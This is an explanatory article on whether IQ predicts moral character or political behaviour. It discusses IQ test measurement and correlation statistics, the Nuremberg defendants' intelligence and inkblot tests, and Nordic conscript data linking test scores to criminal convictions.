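# Does IQ predict moral character or political behaviour?

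## What IQ measures and what a correlation says about one person

An IQ, or intelligence quotient, is a score on an intelligence test, scaled so that the population average is 100. Psychologists have long compared these scores with other facts about people, such as their criminal records, behaviour in games played for money, party choice and voting. Much of this work bears on the old question of whether more intelligent people tend to be more decent, less decent or no different, and whether intelligence influences a person's politics.

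People who argue about whether IQ predicts character or politics tend to start from individuals. A familiar example is the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg, most of whom scored well above average when a prison psychologist tested them. But the research is mostly about averages over large numbers of people, and two groups can have clearly different averages even when their members overlap almost completely. Most historical figures never took an IQ test, so the IQs that books and websites give for them are estimates.

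Moral character means lasting dispositions such as honesty, fairness and concern for others. No test measures it as well as IQ tests measure intelligence, and this causes much of the difficulty in telling whether IQ predicts character.

### What an IQ test samples

The intelligence tests that the American psychologist David Wechsler began have been the most popular in the world for more than half a century, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024). The current adult version, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024 and has 20 subtests, seven of which make up the full-scale IQ. In these seven, the person defines words, explains what two things have in common, copies patterns with blocks, completes visual patterns, works out which shapes would balance a scale, repeats numbers back in ascending order, and matches symbols to digits within a time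 limit. None of these tasks tests whether the person keeps promises or tells the truth. The previous edition used ten core subtests, according to *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, so the choice of tasks depends partly on the test's designers. That choice makes little difference to the result, since full-scale scores on the two editions correlate at 0.92.

People who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, even when the tasks are as different as defining words and arranging blocks. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed a common factor behind it, general intelligence or *g*. Researchers estimate *g* from the correlations among subtests, and a subtest's "g-loading" is its correlation with *g*. Full-scale IQ is a practical approximation of *g*. Psychologists still disagree about whether the pattern comes from one underlying capacity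 or from many that overlap and support one another, but predictions from the score don't depend on the answer.

A raw count of correct answers is meaningful only in comparison with other people's results. For the WAIS-5, the publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024, choosing them to match the census on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. It then converts each raw result into a position among people of the same age, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their mean, and some older tests set it at 16. A score of 115 is one SD above the mean and higher than about 84% of people's scores, while 130 is two SDs above and higher than about 98%. Because an IQ is a place in a ranking, someone with 120 does not have 20% more intelligence than someone with 100.

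An IQ score ranks a person against the sample used to set the test's norms. Through most of the twentieth century, each generation answered more questions correctly than the one before, a trend called the Flynn effect. Someone who takes an old test is therefore compared with a lower-scoring group and gets an inflated score. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* puts the average gain at three points a decade for full-scale IQ, three to four for fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and two for crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge). American guidance on diagnosing intellectual disability accordingly recommends subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms. Review systems disagree about when norms become outdated. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines on reporting test scores, cites some that set the limit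 at 8 years and others that set it at 20.

The rule of three points a decade may no longer hold. When 186 people took both the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5, half in each order, the gap between their two scores was only 1.2 points a decade, and a separate group of 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. Winter and colleagues point to the small samples, and the COVID-19 pandemic fell between the two sets of norms, so the figure could change. Still, it fits the results in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, which reports gains among Danish conscripts from the 1950s to the 1980s and a decline from the early 2000s, with Norwegian gains ending in the mid-1990s. *To g or Not to g?*, which covers 1,187 American children and tests from 1957 to 1999, found that the subtests that gained most were not reliably the ones with the highest g-loadings, so the earlier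 rise was not simply a rise in *g*. Converting a score from the 1940s to today's scale therefore means guessing at a correction that varied by decade, country and kind of task.

### How far to trust one score

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full-scale WAIS-5 has an average reliability of 0.97, and when 201 people took it twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.93. Few psychological measurements are more reliable. The typical error in one person's score, called the standard error of measurement, is the SD times √(1 − reliability), so a reliability of 0.97 gives 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. The sample *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024) from Pearson, the test's publisher, gives an examinee's IQ as 111, with a 95% interval from 106 to 116. The same person scores 124 on verbal comprehension and 97 on working memory, a difference that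 the overall IQ doesn't show.

Errors of this size rarely matter in research on thousands of people, but they can matter a great deal to one person, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Alabama wanted to execute Joseph Smith for a murder. The Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, which Alabama defines as an IQ of 70 or below together with poor everyday functioning that began before age 18. Over about 35 years Smith had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. These scores were close together, but the error range around the 72 reached down to 69 and the range around the 78 reached up to 83. The experts who testified disagreed about how to interpret the five scores, as did the justices and the professional bodies. Justice Alito argued that a person's higher scores are the better guide, while the main American association on intellectual disability held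 that the true figure could lie below all five. In May 2026 the Court dismissed the case without setting a method for interpreting such scores, which left standing a lower court's finding that Smith was intellectually disabled.

This uncertainty is about what the test is designed to measure. Predicting someone's honesty from their IQ score is less certain still, because IQ and honesty are only loosely linked.

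### What stands in for character and politics

Researchers can't observe character directly, and "political behaviour" covers anything from voting to starting a war, so they use stand-ins. Each stand-in is also affected by things other than what it is meant to measure.

| Measure | What it records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral character** | | |
| Criminal convictions | Offences that a court confirmed | Policing, skill at avoiding capture, quality of the defence |
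| Observed cheating | False reports or broken rules in a set task | Size of the reward, risk of exposure |
| Giving | Money or time handed to others | Income, who is watching |
| Personality scales | Answers about one's own or an acquaintance's honesty and kindness | Self-flattery, how much the rater likes the person |
| Historians' ratings | Scores that scholars give to leaders from biographies | Fame, the rater's politics |
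| **Political behaviour** | | |
| Turnout | Whether a person voted | Registration rules, free time |
| Party choice | Which party a person supports | Class, region, the parties on offer |
| Attitudes | Answers on economic and social questions | Wording, the country's current disputes |
| Handling of evidence | How a person judges data that help or hurt their side | Numeracy, prior knowledge |
| Conduct in office | Votes, decisions, scandals, results | Events, the powers of the office |

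Historians' ratings are prone to the halo effect, a rater's tendency to let one good or bad impression influence every other rating. A scholar who admires a president may give him higher ratings for both brilliance and integrity, and the two ratings will then correlate even if the qualities themselves do not.

A result on one of these measures can't be assumed to hold for another. People can be law-abiding and stingy, or generous and unfaithful. Even measures meant to capture the same trait agree only in part. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) reports that two questionnaires for the same personality trait typically correlate at around 0.70, and that a person's own answers correlate at about 0.50 with those of someone who knows them well.

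Two correlations also don't determine a third. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.2 with honesty in a laboratory task, and honesty in the task correlates at 0.5 with honesty in office. Multiplying the two gives 0.1, but they are consistent with any correlation between IQ and honesty in office from about −0.75 to 0.95, so researchers have to measure it directly.

Unreliable measures weaken correlations too. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If an IQ test has a reliability of 0.97 and a character measure has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 shows up as about 0.14. Researchers sometimes correct for this, which is reasonable if they care about the underlying traits, but Mõttus points out that the correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty about where a given person stands.

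### From a correlation to a person

Correlations between 0.15 and 0.25 are the commonest kind in psychology, so 0.2 is a fair figure to practise on. One way to get a feel for it is to draw two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher IQ also scores higher on the other trait. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, worked this out for traits that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution:

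*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

To derive the formula, we subtract the second person's scores from the first's. We plot the difference in IQ on one axis and, on the other, the part of the trait difference that IQ doesn't account for, both in standard units. The cloud of possible pairs is circular, so the probability of landing in a wedge is proportional to its angle. The first person has the higher IQ in half the circle, an angle of π. Within that half, the same person is also higher on the trait in a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing the wedge's angle by π gives the probability that the person with the higher IQ is also higher on the trait, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

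If two traits have a correlation of *r* = 0, a person who scores higher than another on one trait has a 50% chance of scoring higher on the other. At *r* = 0.2 the chance is 56%. Wuensch's teaching note *CL* (2015) gives Dunlap's example of fathers and sons, whose heights correlated at 0.40 in data from the 1890s. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

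Another way is to predict the trait for one person with a known IQ. The best guess, in SDs from the mean, is *r* times the person's IQ in SDs from the mean, and people's actual trait levels spread around that guess with an SD of √(1 − *r*²). Someone with an IQ of 130 is 2 SD above the mean, so at *r* = 0.2 their expected trait level is 0.4 SD above average. The remaining spread is 0.98 SD, compared with 1 SD when the IQ is unknown, so knowing the IQ barely narrows the range of likely trait levels. About a third of people with an IQ of 130 would still fall below average on the trait.

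| *r* | Higher-IQ person of a random pair also leads on the trait | Expected trait level at IQ 130 | Remaining spread | Share of people at IQ 130 who are below average on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | +0.2 SD | 0.99 SD | 42% |
| 0.2 | 56% | +0.4 SD | 0.98 SD | 34% |
| 0.3 | 60% | +0.6 SD | 0.95 SD | 26% |
| 0.5 | 67% | +1.0 SD | 0.87 SD | 12% |

The example of an IQ of 130 makes prediction look better than it usually is, because extreme scores carry the most information. Mõttus divides people into low, middle and high thirds on each of two measures and counts how often the thirds match. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. At a correlation of 0.25, 43.6% of people in the high third on one measure are also in the high third on the other, while 32.9% are in the middle third and 23.6% are in the low third. For people in the middle third, the match rate is 34.3%, barely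 better than guessing. The correlation has to pass 0.40 before more than half of the people who are high on one measure are also high on the other. Gardner and Neufeld's *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual* finds that, for the middle 80% of the population, prediction improves relatively little as the correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

### Why leaders are a hard case

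Presidents, ministers and generals have passed through schools, examinations, parties and elections before anyone studies them, and these filters probably remove most low scorers. When everyone in a group has similar scores, the scores have less room to go along with anything else, and the correlation shrinks. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *u* is the selected group's SD divided by the population's, the correlation inside the group is

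*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Only the spread of IQ changes, while the slope of the relation and the scatter around it stay the same. If *r* = 0.2 in the population and a group's IQ scores spread half as widely (*u* = 0.5), the correlation within the group is 0.1/√0.97, or about 0.10. When two people are picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher IQ also scores higher on the trait is 53% in this group, compared with 56% in the population.

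A weak correlation among leaders doesn't prove that the correlation is also weak among citizens, and a finding about citizens is a poor guide for choosing between two leaders. Small samples also make the correlation among leaders hard to estimate. With forty leaders, the standard error is about 0.16, which is larger than the correlation of 0.10 that a researcher would be trying to detect.

The formula for correcting range restriction assumes that people were selected on IQ alone, but politicians are selected on other traits too. Suppose a party promotes people who are either very able or very trustworthy. The less able people it promotes will mostly have been chosen for their trustworthiness, so ability and trustworthiness will correlate *negatively* among those promoted, even if the two are unrelated in the country at large. Applying the formula to that correlation would only magnify an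 artefact of the selection.

### Family, schooling and siblings

A correlation between IQ and behaviour can also be real but have little to do with intelligence. Children from prosperous homes may get better schools, better health care and safer streets. These advantages may raise their test scores and also make them less likely to acquire a criminal record or more likely to vote. Family background is then a confounder, a common cause that makes test scores and behaviour correlate.

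Schooling is harder to classify because it can be a confounder or part of how intelligence has its effect. Longer schooling may raise test scores (Winter and colleagues list it among the possible causes of the Flynn effect) and may separately change how people behave, which would make it a confounder. But able pupils also stay in school longer. If a high score leads to a degree, and the degree to a steady job and no arrests, a researcher who adjusts for schooling removes part of the effect they set out to measure. Statistical adjustment alone can't determine which of these is happening.

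A sibling comparison deals with part of the problem. Researchers check whether the higher-scoring of two brothers is also less likely to be convicted. Both grew up with the same parents, so what they shared at home (the family's income, the neighbourhood, the parents' own education and habits) can't explain a difference between them. If an association across the whole population vanishes within pairs of brothers, shared family background probably explains it. If half of the association remains, something that differs between brothers contributes to it.

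Something other than intelligence may explain why siblings turn out differently. Full siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people. They also differ in birth order, and can differ in childhood illnesses, head injuries, friends, teachers and how much attention their parents gave them. Brothers may leave school at different ages, which raises the earlier question about schooling again. Siblings also influence each other, and a younger brother who follows an older one into crime will make the pair look more alike than their scores would suggest.

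Measurement error also has a larger effect within sibling pairs. If brothers' scores correlate at 0.5, a test with a reliability of 0.85 measures the difference between them with a reliability of only 0.70, because the subtraction removes much of the real variation and none of the error. Some of the drop in a correlation within sibling pairs may therefore come from measurement error. The original correlation can still be useful for prediction in the population it came from, but it is less useful in groups that differ from that population. If the correlation arises through childhood poverty, for example, a voter can learn little from it about candidates who all grew up rich.

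### Two meanings of "predict"

Suppose that IQ correlates at 0.2 with some measure of honesty, and count the 5% of the population who score lowest on that measure as seriously dishonest. About 7% of people with an IQ of 85 would fall into that group, compared with about 3% of people with an IQ of 115. Among 100,000 people at each IQ, that is about 7,000 against 3,000, a difference large enough to matter to criminologists. Much weaker correlations can also matter at this scale. Mõttus takes the correlation of about 0.05 between conscientiousness and health, assumes that it is causal, and imagines a programme that raises the conscientiousness of 100,000 low scorers. Nearly 2,000 of them would move out of poor health.

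The same figures are a poor guide for an employer or a voter judging one person. About 93 of every hundred people with an IQ of 85 are not in the seriously dishonest group. Anyone who rejected all hundred because of their score would misjudge those 93, and would still miss the three in every hundred people with an IQ of 115 who are in the group.

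## The IQ tests of the Nuremberg defendants

After the Second World War, the four main Allied powers tried the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany before a tribunal at Nuremberg. The trial ran from November 1945 to October 1946, with 21 defendants present and one more, Martin Bormann, tried in his absence. Two American officers, the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert, studied the prisoners in their cells. They used interviews, personality tests and a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, an adult intelligence test published in 1939.

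Gilbert measured the defendants' IQs, according to History Room, a history website. The scores averaged 128 and ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of Germany's central bank. On the test's scale, 80 to 119 was normal and 128 or more was "very superior", a level that about 2.2% of people reach, according to The Vintage News (2016). Twelve of the 21 men reached it. Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate how high the scores were. An article on Nuremberg.media, a website about the trial, describes even Streicher's score as considerably above average, but about a third of people would score higher than 106.

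Hermann Göring, the most senior Nazi on trial, was delighted to have scored 138 on the IQ test. He declared the test unreliable after learning that Schacht and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had run the occupied Netherlands, had both scored higher. The story comes from *Bats and Dancing Bears*, Najafi's interview with Eric Zillmer, a neuropsychologist who later collected the prisoners' personality tests.

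### Problems with the scores

These scores deserve less trust than a modern IQ score. Two published lists disagree about Konstantin von Neurath, foreign minister until 1938, who has 125 on the website Famous Trials and 123 on History Room. The difference changes the group's average by only 0.1. The lists match on the other twenty men, but this does little to confirm the numbers because both lists probably come from the same original.

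Translation is a bigger worry. A word that most Americans can define may have a rarer German equivalent, and a general-knowledge question may be harder for someone who went to school in Munich. The norms were also American, so a score of 128 ranked a German politician against Americans. It isn't clear which subtests Gilbert used. Testers sometimes drop the ones that translate badly and estimate the total from the rest. The total then depends more on the remaining subtests, so a man who is much better with words than with patterns could gain or lose several points.

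The adjustment for age affects the ranking most. Older people tend to get fewer questions right, so scoring them against their own age group raises their scores. Nuremberg.media puts this increase at 15 to 20% of the score for the oldest defendants. Schacht was 68, and without this increase his 143 would have been between 114 and 122. He did very well for a man of 68, but Göring, who was 52, may have answered more questions correctly.

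Captivity could have raised or lowered the scores. The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind* describes the prisoners living in solitary confinement, with a light always on, a guard at each door and fifteen minutes a day to walk outside. Doctors were weaning Göring off morphine. But the men were also bored and eager to do well. Zillmer says they competed with one another and asked for another try when they got something wrong. If Gilbert ever allowed a second try, he departed from the standard procedure, and the scores are too high.

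The examiners weren't neutral. Dimsdale (2013) reports in *Anatomy of Malice*, a lecture on the prison tests, that they judged whether prisoners were fit for trial, kept up their morale and advised the prosecution, while also pursuing their own ambitions. Defendants could have reasons to look more or less capable than they were. Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, claimed to have lost his memory, and the judges asked whether he had "sufficient intellect" to follow the trial and defend himself, according to the transcript for 30 November 1945 on PHDN. Hess then told the court that he had been faking for tactical reasons. His IQ score of 120 may be too low if he was still faking when he took the test.

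Even allowing for errors in the scores, the defendants were well above average as a group. If every score were ten points too high, the corrected average would still be 118, and only Streicher would fall below 100. The errors matter much more for comparisons between defendants.

### Scores and verdicts

The judges acquitted three of the men, imprisoned seven and sentenced eleven to death. With the scores from Famous Trials, the averages fall as the outcomes get worse:

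| Outcome | Defendants and their IQs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Acquitted | Schacht 143, Papen 134, Fritzsche 130 | 135.7 |
| Prison | Dönitz 138, Raeder 134, Schirach 130, Speer 128, Neurath 125, Funk 124, Hess 120 | 128.4 |
| Death | Seyss-Inquart 141, Göring 138, Frank 130, Keitel 129, Ribbentrop 129, Jodl 127, Rosenberg 127, Frick 124, Sauckel 118, Kaltenbrunner 113, Streicher 106 | 125.6 |

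The groups in this table are too small to give much support to the idea that intelligence restrains people from evil, though their averages fit it. There are 1,330 ways to pick three men from these 21, and 63 of them (about 5%) give an average at least as high as that of the three acquitted men. In 157 of them (about 12%), the average is at least as far from 128 as theirs, in either direction. The gap between the condemned men and those sent to prison is mostly due to Streicher. Without him, the condemned average 127.6, less than a point below the men sent to prison.

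Age also complicates the comparison, because two of the acquitted, Schacht and the former chancellor Franz von Papen, were in their late sixties. Taking 15 to 20% off their scores would lower the average of the acquitted to between 117 and 122. The other averages would also fall, but probably by less, because a smaller share of those men were that old.

The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that a verdict doesn't measure character. The judges were deciding whether the prosecution had proved particular charges. According to History Room, Schacht and Papen faced only two of the four charges, conspiracy and waging aggressive war, so we can't infer anything from their acquittals about their part in war crimes or crimes against humanity. German courts later convicted both Schacht and Hans Fritzsche, a radio propagandist and the third defendant acquitted at Nuremberg, according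 to Famous Trials.

The defendants' sentences are no better as a measure. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, estimated how many slave workers his factories needed, and Fritz Sauckel had them rounded up and deported to Germany. The judges found both men guilty of war crimes and crimes against humanity, but sentenced Speer, whose IQ was 128, to twenty years in prison and Sauckel, whose IQ was 118, to death by hanging. They may have thought Sauckel's part was worse. But the two men also behaved differently in court. Speer condemned the regime and accepted some of the blame, while Sauckel seemed confused for most of the trial. An intelligent defendant may find it easier to choose a good strategy, instruct his lawyer and withstand cross-examination. If so, the more intelligent men would tend to get lighter sentences even if all were equally guilty.

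### A counterexample and a rate

The scores do refute the claim that highly intelligent people don't take part in atrocities. Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland, had an IQ of 130, and the prosecution quoted his diary on the need to eliminate the Jews. Seyss-Inquart, who scored 141, worked with the SS to shoot opponents of the occupation or send them to concentration camps. One counterexample disproves a claim about all intelligent people, and Nuremberg supplies several, so an error of a few points in any one score hardly matters.

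Most people who ask whether intelligence goes with decency have a weaker claim in mind, that intelligent people are less likely than others to take part in such crimes. Testing this requires knowing how many people of high and of lower intelligence took part and how many of each did not. The Nuremberg scores cover only a few of those who took part.

Comparing the defendants with the general population can easily give an absurd answer. Twelve of the 21 men (57%) scored at least 128, compared with about 2.2% of people in general. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a person who scored that high was almost 60 times as likely to end up in the Nuremberg dock as a person who scored lower, since (0.57/0.022) ÷ (0.43/0.978) is about 59. Intelligence surely doesn't make people 60 times as likely to commit atrocities. These men, three of whom had doctorates, were on trial because they had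 run ministries, armed forces and a central bank, and jobs like these go mostly to able people under any government.

It would be fairer to compare the defendants with Germans of similar rank who resigned or refused orders, or with ministers and admirals in other countries. If those people also averaged 128, IQ would not help predict which high officials take part in atrocities. Gilbert had no such group to test. The defendants also weren't a complete set of Nazi leaders, since Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels were already dead (the IQs that circulate for Hitler are guesses). The scores also can't be used to estimate the IQs of the camp guards and soldiers who did most of the killing.

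Range restriction also weakens any comparison among the defendants themselves, whose scores have an SD of only about 9.

### Were the men psychologically abnormal?

Someone could still argue that intelligence normally makes people decent and that the Nazi leaders were exceptions because they were mentally disturbed. Kelley and Gilbert disagreed about whether the leaders were mentally disturbed.

In a paper published in 1946, before the verdicts, Kelley described the defendants as "essentially sane". He thought people like them existed in every country, and that men like Göring ran businesses and political machines in the United States. Gilbert thought the defendants had a distinct psychopathology. He called Göring an "aggressive psychopath", according to Jewish Review of Books' *Psychology at Nuremberg*. Kelley did suspect brain damage in Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation,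 who hanged himself before the trial. A pathologist then found that Ley's frontal lobes had shrunk, but thought alcohol was a more likely cause than the head injuries Kelley had in mind. Ley was not one of the 21 men with IQ scores.

Gilbert and Kelley both relied on long conversations with the prisoners. Gilbert wrote notes immediately after his conversations and published them in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). According to *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials* (Neuroskeptic), Kelley claimed to have spent 80 hours with each prisoner. This is hard to believe, because he was there for about five months, and 80 hours with each of 21 men would have taken about eleven hours a day, every day.

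Kelley and Gilbert also used the Rorschach test, in which people look at ten inkblots and say what each might be. The tester interprets what they see and which parts of the blot they respond to. Kelley had co-written a manual on the test but needed an interpreter. Gilbert spoke German but had trained in social psychology and had little experience of diagnostic testing. Kelley tested eight of the prisoners and Gilbert tested sixteen, including five whom Kelley also tested, for a total of nineteen.

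Gilbert's and Kelley's readings of the inkblot tests depended heavily on what they already thought of each defendant. Göring had flicked at a red spot on one card, and Gilbert told him after the verdict that this showed he was a moral coward who wanted to wipe away the blood. Gilbert also judged from the inkblots that Göring was of average intelligence, although Göring had scored 138 on the IQ test. Kelley saw intelligence and ambition in Göring's inkblot answers.

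Gilbert and Kelley fell out before anyone could compare their evidence properly. Gilbert accused Kelley of stealing his notes and doctoring the records, and Kelley threatened to sue if Gilbert used his Rorschach material in a book. According to Jewish Currents, Molly Harrower, an American authority on the Rorschach, asked leading psychologists to review the tests a few years after the trial, and all of them refused. The records were not published until 1975. Two experts, Miale and Selzer, then published an interpretation of them. They took the dancing figures Göring described as a sign of "hypomanic defense" and the figures' red hats as a sign that he cared about status. But they knew whose answers they were reading, and their method was so flexible that it would have been hard not to find something wrong with him.

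In her own study in the mid-1970s, Harrower removed that advantage by taking the names off the Nuremberg records and mixing them with records from Unitarian ministers and psychiatric outpatients. Ten Rorschach experts then tried to pick out the war criminals and did no better than chance. This result fits Kelley's view better than Gilbert's, because a severe disorder shared by the Nazi leaders should have helped the experts identify them. It doesn't prove that the men were normal, since the Rorschach may be bad at detecting whatever set them apart.

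Later readings of the records found some patterns but no common illness. In 1978 the psychologist Barry Ritzler concluded that the leaders as a group were not psychotic, though their answers partly resembled those of "successful psychopaths", people who are opportunistic but not especially impulsive or sadistic. Zillmer, who studied the records with Harrower and Ritzler for a 1995 book, found that the men differed more than they resembled one another. Hess is the only one he clearly treats as mentally ill, with Streicher a possible second. Streicher had the lowest IQ of the 21 and Hess the fourth lowest, so mental illness does little to explain the conduct of the highest scorers, such as Göring and Seyss-Inquart.

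## Test scores and criminal convictions

The Nuremberg scores left open whether intelligent people are less likely than others to do serious harm. Military and court records in the Nordic countries can answer a version of that question. For decades, Finland, Norway and Sweden called up most young men for military service and gave them an intelligence test. Researchers can link each man's score to his police or court record and compare rates of recorded crime at different levels of intelligence. Women did not have to serve, so the results apply only to men.

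Earlier research mostly studied prisoners and other known offenders, and its results varied widely. In fifty studies from 1910 to 1914, researchers classed an average of 51% of delinquents in institutions as "feebleminded", according to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime*. In 1931 the criminologist Edwin Sutherland compared adult offenders with army draftees and found almost no difference in their scores. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) cites a more recent estimate that offenders score about eight IQ points below the population average.

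### The Nordic results

For *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) compared the test scores of 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987, grouped into nine bands, with official records of their offences. By age 21, men in the lowest three bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men in the highest three, according to a passage quoted in Thompson's *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015). Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose. The pattern was much the same for verbal, mathematical and spatial scores, which counts against an older idea that poor verbal skills matter most.

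A much larger and longer Swedish study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), linked the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 to convictions for violent crime up to 2009, when they were about 34 to 48 years old. Violent crime included assault, robbery, homicide, threats and arson, but not sexual crimes. The Swedish scale also has nine bands, with a mean of 5 and an SD of 2, so each band equals 7.5 IQ points. Men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 and men with one averaged 3.8, a gap of about 10 IQ points. Those convicted of homicide averaged 3.6, hardly lower than the 3.8 for assault.

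Among the full brothers in the Swedish data, men with a violent conviction scored an average of 0.72 SD lower than men without one. (The paper's conclusion gives a gap of more than one SD, which doesn't match its own averages.) Since only 6.6% of these men had a violent conviction, this gap corresponds to a correlation of about −0.18 between score and conviction, which is an ordinary size in psychology.

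*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) looked at when police in Norway first charged men born between 1977 and 1981. The risk of a first charge peaked in the late teens or around 20, when it was 6 to 17 times as high in the lowest-scoring group as in the highest, depending on the offence. The gap was widest for theft and violence, and narrowest for alcohol and drug offences. These ratios are larger than the Finnish ratio partly because they compare the two extremes of the scale.

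The most recent of these studies, from 2025, covers nearly 500,000 Swedish men who had a convicted parent, according to Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods*. The criminologist Sofi Oskarsson and her colleagues followed some of them for up to 48 years. After adjusting for birth year and the family's social class, they found that men in the top three score bands were convicted at 0.18 to 0.40 times the rate of men in the bottom three, depending on the type of crime. The pattern was similar among men whose parents had no convictions, so a high score doesn't seem to protect only men from troubled families.

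### Out of 1,000 men

Ratios like these can hide how many men in every band stay out of court. Frisell and colleagues fitted a probit model, which turns a score into a probability by way of the normal distribution. Their coefficient is −0.19 per band. If we choose the constant so that the overall rate matches the 6.6% among full brothers, the probability of a violent conviction is

*P* = Φ(−0.63 − 0.19 × band)

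where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Of 1,000 men | Band 3 (IQ about 85) | Band 7 (IQ about 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of a violent crime | 115 | 25 |
| Not convicted of one | 885 | 975 |

A man in band 3 was therefore over four times as likely to have a violent conviction as a man in band 7. But almost nine in ten men in band 3 had no violent conviction.

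### Poverty, school and self-control

Growing up in a poor family might lead to both low scores and more crime. Frisell and colleagues tested this by adjusting for household income, whether the mother was single, and town size. The coefficient moved only from −0.19 to −0.18. But these measures are crude, taken from a census in 1970 or 1975, and could miss much of what matters about a childhood.

Galloway and Pudney had better information. They knew how many years each parent had worked before the child turned 15, how much schooling the parents had, and whether the family had gone through a divorce or a death. The risk of a first charge was much lower for men whose fathers had higher education than for men whose fathers had only compulsory schooling, and for violent crime it was almost 60% lower. Yet adjusting for family history, place and birth year reduced the link between test scores and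 crime only slightly, so the family circumstances researchers have measured explain little of why low scorers offend more.

School failure is another possible explanation. A boy who struggles in class may come to dislike school, skip it and fall in with others who do the same. Some studies find that the link between IQ and delinquency shrinks after adjustment for school performance. Frisell and colleagues distrust this evidence because other things may cause both bad marks and delinquency, in which case adjusting for marks introduces bias. They also point out that low IQ is associated with conduct problems even before children start school, so school failure may strengthen the link but can't explain all of it.

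Bad behaviour could also lower test scores, if badly behaved boys learn less or don't try on the test. Men in the Swedish studies took the test at about 18, and some already had convictions by then. Oskarsson's team repeated their analysis without these men, and the results hardly changed. The repeated analysis accounts for early convictions, but not for years of truancy that never led to court.

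Impulsiveness is harder to separate from intelligence. People who act without thinking may do badly on timed tests and also get into more fights. When Swedish men were called up for military service, a psychologist interviewed each of them and rated his emotional stability, persistence, resistance to stress and ability to work in a group. In the 2025 study, men with the highest ratings were convicted at 0.25 to 0.44 times the rate of those with the lowest, so the interview predicted convictions nearly as well as the intelligence test. The two measures correlated at 0.39, but the researchers analysed them separately, so the study doesn't show how much of the intelligence result would remain among men with equal self-control. Impatience seems to matter less. In research that measured both, a preference for quick rewards was about a third as strongly linked to crime as intelligence was.

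These results make it hard to accept Stewart-Williams's claim in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that intelligence is "head and shoulders above" poverty, peers and personality as a factor in crime.

Differences in ability can also lead to differences in crime among people who plan ahead equally well. Galloway and Pudney show this with a model of a teenager deciding whether to steal. Stealing brings in some money now, but it takes time away from school and risks a criminal record, both of which reduce later earnings. Abler teenagers usually gain more from education, so they have more to lose. Under plausible assumptions, they steal less in the model even though everyone in it has the same tastes and makes decisions equally well. The model fits theft better than unplanned crimes such as drunken fights.

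### How much survives among brothers

In the Swedish data, 14.1% of half-brothers had a violent conviction, compared with 6.6% of full brothers. The half-brothers also scored about half a band lower on average, but by the formula above, that would raise the rate to only about 8%. Most of the difference must come from something else about these men or their families.

Two earlier sibling comparisons found no significant link within families, but one had only 105 delinquents and their siblings, and the other had 411 London twins. Frisell and colleagues had 119,195 pairs of full brothers who grew up together, as well as thousands of pairs of half-brothers. A smaller drop is also to be expected from measurement error, and they calculated how large it would be if the test's reliability lay between 0.8 and 0.9:

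| Pairs | Coefficient across all the men | Coefficient within pairs | Expected within pairs from measurement error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |

Among full brothers, slightly more than half of the association remains, or about 60 to 70% after allowing for measurement error. A coefficient of −0.10 means that if one brother scored in band 3 and the other in band 7, their chances of a violent conviction would be roughly 8% and 4%, compared with 11.5% and 2.5% for unrelated men with the same scores.

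The drop is largest for full brothers and smallest for half-brothers who grew up apart, which points to influences that boys share when they live together. Frisell and colleagues suggest that parenting, including neglect or abuse, may be one of them, but this is a guess because they did not measure parenting.

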